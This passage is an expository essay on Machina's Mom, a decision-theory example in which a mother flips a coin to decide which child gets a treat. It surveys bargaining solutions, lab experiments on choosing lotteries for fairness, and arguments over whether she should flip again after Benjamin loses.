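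A person is "probabilistically sophisticated" if events matter to their choices only through their probabilities. In the paper that named Machina's Mom, Grant gives conditions under which a person can be probabilistically sophisticated without obeying independence or monotonicity. Machina and David Schmeidler had given such conditions in 1992 for people who break independence, but theirs required a form of monotonicity, which excluded the mother.

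Chew and Sagi find Grant's argument convincing and offer a simple way to recover her probabilities. They call two events exchangeable if a person never minds swapping the results attached to them. If the mother doesn't care whether Abigail wins on heads and Benjamin on tails or the reverse, and the same holds for every other pair of results, she treats heads and tails as equally likely. Similarly, if she doesn't mind swapping the results attached to any two of the die rolls "1 or 2", "3 or 4" and "5 or 6", she gives each a probability of one third. So she can know the odds exactly and choose consistently based on them, and she disagrees with expected utility theory only about what makes one set of odds better than another.

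### The same flip in bargaining theory

Two solutions from bargaining theory also prescribe the mother's coin flip, though they were not designed for her problem. In 1950 John Nash proposed that two people who must agree or else get nothing extra should choose the option with the largest product of their gains. If Abigail and Benjamin bargain over the treat and Abigail's chance is p, the product is p × (1 − p). This is 0 for a sure gift to either child and reaches its maximum of ¼ at even odds, so the Nash solution prescribes the flip. Peitler points out that the rival solution of Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky does too. An arbitrator who follows expected utility theory therefore could not choose either solution.

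Peitler wants a solution that such an arbitrator could choose, and so adds an axiom called "no benefit of randomization". It requires that any option chosen when lotteries are unavailable also be among those chosen when lotteries are available. The Nash solution violates this axiom. Suppose the treat is worth 1 to whichever child gets it, and the other child gets a biscuit worth 0.2. Without lotteries, the product of their utilities is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 whichever child gets the treat, so the solution allows either. With lotteries, a fair flip gives each child 0.6 and a product of 0.36, so the solution no longer allows giving the treat to either child for certain.

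Under a companion axiom, if two options are both among those chosen, so is any lottery between them. With some standard conditions, these axioms lead to what Peitler calls the relative utilitarian solution, which rescales each person's utility so that disagreement is worth 0 and their best option is worth 1, and then picks the highest total. For the single treat, the total is p + (1 − p) = 1 at any odds, so the solution permits a flip but doesn't require one. Because of the rescaling, this is true even if Benjamin likes the treat less than Abigail does.

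### How many people choose the flip

The closest test of the example is a pair of hypothetical questions that Sandroni and colleagues added to an unrelated experiment. They asked 56 people to imagine being a mother with two children and one candy, and about 95 per cent chose the coin. Many respondents may only have been breaking a tie, so the researchers told another 101 people that the candy was green, that the first child liked green best and that the second preferred red. Of this group, 67 per cent chose the coin, and the rest gave the candy to the first child. The ex ante formula would also recommend the coin to any mother who thought the candy worth more than a third as much to the second child as to the first. But the respondents' choices had no real consequences, which made the coin easier to choose.

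Their main experiments, in Munich in 2008, used real money and 388 participants, mostly students. In the basic version, 92 people formed pairs, and one member of each pair chose between €7.50 for themselves with nothing for their partner, €5 each, and a lottery with an even chance of either outcome. Of the choosers, 44 per cent took the €7.50, 28 per cent chose €5 each and 28 per cent took the lottery. In a second version, with 96 other participants, the lottery cost each member of the pair €0.10, and 21 per cent of the choosers still took it, so indifference is an unlikely explanation. In a third version, 60 people could keep one euro, give it to the German Red Cross or let chance decide. A quarter left it to chance, although the charity would never know, so they can't have been trying to impress the recipient.

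Unlike the mother, these people had money of their own at stake. The basic version also offered an equal split for certain, so nobody needed a lottery to treat their partner equally. The lottery gave the chooser €6.25 on average and the partner €2.50, which may have appealed as a compromise between selfishness and generosity. Neither W nor Saito's formula can explain that choice, because both are linear as long as the chooser never falls behind the partner, so the lottery's value is exactly halfway between the values of keeping and sharing. The form that Grant and colleagues use can explain it if the chooser finds keeping and sharing about equally attractive. The Red Cross version is closer to the mother's problem, because its lottery did even out the chances. Saito cites that version in support of the weighted average.

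Other experimenters have let people choose the odds, in steps of a tenth, between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner. Substantial shares of participants again chose a mixture, and some did so even when one option left both people with nothing. A weighted average of ex ante and ex post scores also has trouble explaining that choice. If a division scores W, a lottery that gives that division with probability p and leaves both people with nothing otherwise scores p × W on either method, so the best p is 0 or 1 unless W is zero.

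Sandroni and colleagues also ran a version in which the choice affected nobody else. They offered 48 people €7.50, or €5 with a coffee mug and tea bags, or a lottery with an even chance of either. Only 6 per cent took the lottery, while 54 per cent chose the money and 40 per cent the mug. The lottery's share was still only 8 per cent when they left out the tea, and 11 per cent when they also lowered the price of the mug. The people who took the lottery in the basic social version were also not simply bad at following expected utility theory. Afterwards the choosers answered the Allais problem, a pair of hypothetical choices between large sums in which many people break independence. In that problem 35 per cent of them violated the theory, but only one of those people had also chosen the lottery.

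## Why the mother does not flip again

In Machina's story, the mother flips the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin then reminds his mother that she prefers a flip to giving Abigail the treat, and argues that she should therefore flip again. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) give her answer as "sorry kid, you had your chance."

Benjamin may be a sore loser, but his argument seems to follow from his mother's own preferences. It has three premises:

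1. The mother strictly prefers a fair flip to giving Abigail the treat.
2. What she should do at any point depends only on what can still happen.
3. She can still either give Abigail the treat or flip a coin, just as she could at the start.

The second premise is consequentialism. If all three premises are true, she should flip again.

The argument for flipping again applies equally after the second flip and the third, whichever child has won. A mother who accepted it every time would never hand over the treat. If bedtime limited her to three flips, only the last would decide who got the treat. If each flip cost her a penny, she would keep paying as long as she valued a flip at a penny more than a sure gift. Her losses would have no limit, even though one penny could have bought the fair flip she wanted.

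Gul and Lantto credit Peter Hammond with the general result behind this. Suppose someone will get Z if a coin lands tails, and must choose between X and Y if it lands heads. A consequentialist who prefers X to Y will choose X on heads. If that choice also has to match the plan they preferred at the start, they must have preferred the mixture of X and Z to the mixture of Y and Z, as independence requires. The mother breaks independence, so she has to give up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency.

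### The chance Benjamin has already had

Machina gives up consequentialism. In a passage that Gul and Lantto quote, he says that a risk someone has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" but still relevant. Most people think this way about ordinary goods. Someone who has just had lunch may not want another, even though the menu is still the same. In the same way, Benjamin has had his chance of the treat, and his mother takes that into account.

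Bradley and Stefánsson calculate that if the mother flips again only when Abigail wins, Abigail has to win twice to get the treat. Her chance is then ½ × ½ = ¼, and Benjamin's is ¾.

| The mother's plan | Abigail's chance | Benjamin's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Give the treat to the winner | ½ | ½ |
| Flip again only if Abigail wins | ¼ | ¾ |
| Flip again whoever wins | ½ | ½ |

The mother prefers even odds to any others, so she should refuse Benjamin another flip. Her preference has not changed since the toss, but she applies it to the whole plan, including what she would have done if the coin had landed tails.

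The last row of the table shows a limit to this argument. If the mother would have given Abigail a second flip too, the children's chances are still equal and flipping twice is pointless. She then has a reason to refuse only if flipping takes time or effort, or if she can see that the requests will never end. Bradley and Stefánsson mention another explanation that also covers this case, which is that once the coin has landed in Abigail's favour, the treat belongs to her and Benjamin no longer has a claim to it.

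### Sticking to a plan without being forced to

Even a mother who ignored the past could avoid a second flip by committing herself in advance, for example by asking a neighbour to toss the coin and hand the treat to the winner. In *Buy-in Before Randomization*, jefftk (2022) describes a milder method he uses with his children. When he flipped a coin to decide whose hair to wash first, the loser would object with reasons such as "I have longer hair!" He now flips only if the children agree beforehand to accept the result, with a time-out for anyone who fusses.

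Both methods work by changing what will happen later. Machina's mother doesn't need them, because once the coin has landed she wants to give Abigail the treat. *Who Are I* (2021) describes the people Machina had in mind, whom he called "γ-people", as adjusting their preferences over time to remain consistent. Resolute choice, strictly understood, is slightly different, because a resolute mother might wish to flip again, though in practice she would refuse, just as Machina's mother does.

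Commitment can also be expensive. If the mother pays the neighbour, she is worse off, whichever way the coin lands, than if she had tossed it herself and kept to the result. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) considers such a sure loss better evidence of irrationality than a mere change of mind, but argues that it still doesn't show that people must satisfy expected utility theory. If someone values some gambles for their own sake, an outsider who counts only the final outcomes can't show that they have failed by their own standards. If they value gambles only as a means to good outcomes, the loss is a real failure, but they could have avoided it by keeping to the plan without paying anyone.

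Trautmann and Wakker apply Machina's reply to fair procedures in general. In their game, a random device proposes how to divide a pie between two people. One of them, the responder, can accept the offer or refuse it and leave both with nothing. Suppose the device is equally likely to offer the responder the whole pie or none of it. A responder offered none may still accept, because the device could just as easily have offered the whole pie. Benjamin is in the same position when the coin favours Abigail.

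Someone who cares only about final shares has no reason to consider the offer that didn't come up, but someone who cares about the procedure must consider it both before and after the draw, or they will abandon the plan once they know the result. Trautmann and Wakker suggest that organisations can help people keep to such plans. For instance, an employee might accept an unattractive project if the firm gives everyone the same chance of the good ones and a contract, which resolute people wouldn't need, prevents employees from leaving after an unlucky draw.

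### When the toss has a price

Bradley and Stefánsson also consider a case in which giving the good to the winner of a toss is slightly wasteful. To adapt it to the family, suppose there is a third child, Rosie. The mother can give Rosie a treat worth 1. Alternatively, she can toss a coin between Abigail and Benjamin, but the winner will get a slightly smaller treat, worth 0.95. If a half-chance is worth 0.6 of the good itself, as in the earlier example of diminishing value, the toss is worth

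0.6 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 1.14.

She therefore prefers the toss to giving the treat to Rosie. But after the toss, she seems to have a choice between giving the treat to the winner, which has a value of 0.95, and giving it to Rosie, which has a value of 1.

A myopic mother, who does whatever looks best at each moment, tosses the coin and then gives the treat to Rosie however the coin lands, so neither Abigail nor Benjamin could have won. A sophisticated mother predicts her own later choices and plans around them. She sees that she would choose Rosie after the toss, so she gives Rosie the treat straight away and gets 1 instead of 1.14. A resolute mother tosses the coin and gives the smaller treat to the winner.

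Bradley and Stefánsson say that most decision theorists think rational people are sophisticated, and they argue that a sophisticated mother can be resolute too. If chances are good in themselves, the toss benefits both Abigail and Benjamin, even the loser, but only if the mother does what she planned. Giving the treat to Rosie would destroy that benefit. So keeping to the plan is still best after the toss, and the mother can foresee this. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls this combination of foresight and resolve "wise choice".

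This argument relies on comparing only two plans. The mother could instead give Rosie the full treat on heads and Benjamin the smaller one on tails. That plan is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 1.17, more than either of the others. So if Abigail wins on heads, and Benjamin would have received the treat on tails, switching to Rosie moves a half-chance from one child to another and wastes less. The value of chances therefore doesn't explain on its own why the mother shouldn't switch. Abigail must also have some right to the treat once she has won the toss, as in the explanation based on ownership.

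### How much of the past counts

Machina's reply makes decisions more complicated. Normally, people can decide what to do if it rains without deciding what to do if it is sunny. Gul and Lantto describe someone who finds two plans for getting to work equally good: drive in rain and cycle in sun, or take the bus in rain and walk in sun. Driving in rain and walking in sun should then be just as good. The mother can't combine plans like this. She is equally happy with "Abigail on heads, Benjamin on tails" and "Benjamin on heads, Abigail on tails", but if she combines the first half of the first plan with the second half of the second, Abigail gets the treat either way.

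*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) accepts this loss of separability as necessary for resolute choice. Solving a decision tree in the usual way, from the last choices backwards, is then at best an aid. The paper instead models a person's successive selves as players who share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another. They look for a compromise between the person's present and future wishes, and following the original plan completely is only one possibility.

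It is also unclear how far back the mother should look. If Benjamin lost yesterday's flip, he had an even chance then, so on Machina's view she owes him nothing extra today. But if she simply gave yesterday's treat to Abigail, she might make up for it by giving today's to Benjamin. How far back she should look depends on whether she is planning for one day or for both. And if every past chance counts, Harsanyi's lottery of birth might count too. With Machina's reply, she can follow a plan from a given starting point, but she still needs a way to choose that point.

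Bradley and Stefánsson's account suggests a partial answer: the past matters when it has given someone a benefit that a later choice would take away. They don't recommend resoluteness in every case. In a version of Ellsberg's puzzle, someone prefers a bet with known odds but, before choosing, learns something that makes the odds unknown. Sticking to the original bet would preserve no benefit and would ignore the new information. Here they instead doubt that people must value a plan carried out in stages exactly as they would a single lottery with the same outcomes. They draw on Hill (2020), who argues that theorists have formalised dynamic consistency wrongly, and that a better version removes the conflict with theories that reject expected utility.

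Gul and Lantto raise a more direct challenge. Machina could explain some changes of behaviour by the disappointment or elation people feel after a gamble, but the first flip took away none of the mother's options, so she has nothing to be disappointed about. They therefore propose a weaker form of consequentialism. If the option someone liked best at the start is available again later, and they have no new options, it must still be among their best choices. Benjamin could appeal to this rule, because a fair flip was his mother's favourite option and she can still have one.

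Gul and Lantto prove that, for anyone who is dynamically consistent and has continuous preferences that favour better prizes, this rule is equivalent to a condition called betweenness. Betweenness requires a person who is indifferent between two lotteries to be indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. The mother breaks this condition. In a footnote, however, Gul and Lantto set her example aside because it concerns fairness with indivisible prizes, which they say may be less relevant to a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. This leaves Machina with a good answer. The mother has the same options as before, but Benjamin bore the risk, and his situation has changed.

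Bradley and Stefánsson accept that counting past chances can be a form of redescription. If we include the children's earlier chances in the outcomes, the mother can accept Benjamin's second premise and reject his third, because she could not have chosen "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" without tossing a coin. If we leave those chances out, she has to reject the second premise. She refuses Benjamin either way, so the choice mainly affects which axioms we say she breaks. In Machina's version, her initial ranking of the plans determines what she should do after each result, so she cannot justify whatever she likes.

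### Do people stick to the draw?

Trautmann and Wakker suspected that most people are less likely than Machina's mother to stand by the result of a draw. Before a draw, people can see both possible results and naturally judge the procedure. Afterwards, they notice the unequal result more. Trautmann and Wakker wrote that every parent of two or more children has seen a child object to a fair draw after losing it, but they knew of no study that had explicitly reported such reversals.

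Andreoni and colleagues tested this with 702 participants in San Diego, who helped decide which of two poor Kenyan families would receive $10. Each draw used 20 lottery tickets. A computer divided ten of them between the families, and the participant then divided the other ten. If the computer gave all ten of its tickets to family A, the participant could make the families' chances equal by giving all ten of theirs to family B.

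In some rounds, participants then learned that the winning ticket was one of their own ten, and they unexpectedly got to divide those tickets again. In the example, family B is now certain to win, just as Abigail is after the coin lands. Splitting the ten tickets equally amounts to flipping again and has the same effect on the overall chances, giving family A three quarters and family B one quarter.

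The main experiment produced 478 such opportunities, from 239 people. In 44.3 per cent of them, the participant first made the overall chances equal and then switched to an equal split of their own ten tickets. The participant made the overall chances equal and kept them that way in only 17.2 per cent. Many of those who switched weren't indifferent. Another group could earn ten cents by undoing their revisions, and they refused in 56 per cent of cases.

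If people regarded switching as a weakness, those most prone to it should have wanted to prevent it. The researchers let 72 participants give up the right to revise their choices. Participants gave it up 40.6 per cent of the time, kept it 30.2 per cent of the time, and otherwise said they didn't care. But those who had switched to an equal split at both earlier opportunities gave up the right only 17 per cent of the time. Those who had never revised gave it up more than 65 per cent of the time, perhaps to avoid entering their choices twice.

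A further 46 people wrote instructions in advance for what to do if the winning ticket was one of theirs. 57 per cent of the instructions divided the tickets equally, and only 16 per cent kept the overall chances equal. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a consistent preference for a simple rule, which is to divide whatever remains equally if someone has already been lucky. One participant explained a revision as the "same thing as the first time."

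Apparently, then, many people would find Benjamin's argument convincing, and might even plan the second flip in advance. But starting again was easier in the experiment than it would be for the mother. The families had not agreed to let the first draw settle the matter, and neither family knew it was about to win. A participant who split the tickets again didn't have to disappoint a child who had just won a toss. The results also don't show that splitting the tickets again is fair, since doing so makes the overall chances unequal.

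In another experiment, 202 people played in pairs in a position like the children's. A random draw decided which player would be offered €9 and which €1. If either player refused, both got €2, so the loser could gain a euro by refusing, as Benjamin could gain by getting his mother to flip again. When players knew the odds were even, 37 per cent of those who decided before the draw agreed to accept the €1 if they lost, and 30 per cent of losers who decided afterwards accepted it. When players didn't know the odds, the shares were 46 and 24 per cent. The drop after the draw was only marginally significant even when the researchers combined the two versions.

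Those who decided beforehand could change their minds once they knew the result. Across both versions, 21 people had agreed to accept the €1 and then lost, and ten of them changed their minds. This experiment shows more about Benjamin than about his mother, who has no money at stake. Accepting also raised the pair's total from €4 to €10, so some players may have accepted to increase the total rather than because the draw was fair. Players also couldn't be sure that their partners would have accepted a loss. Abigail has the same problem, because she never had an even chance if her mother gives in whenever Benjamin loses.
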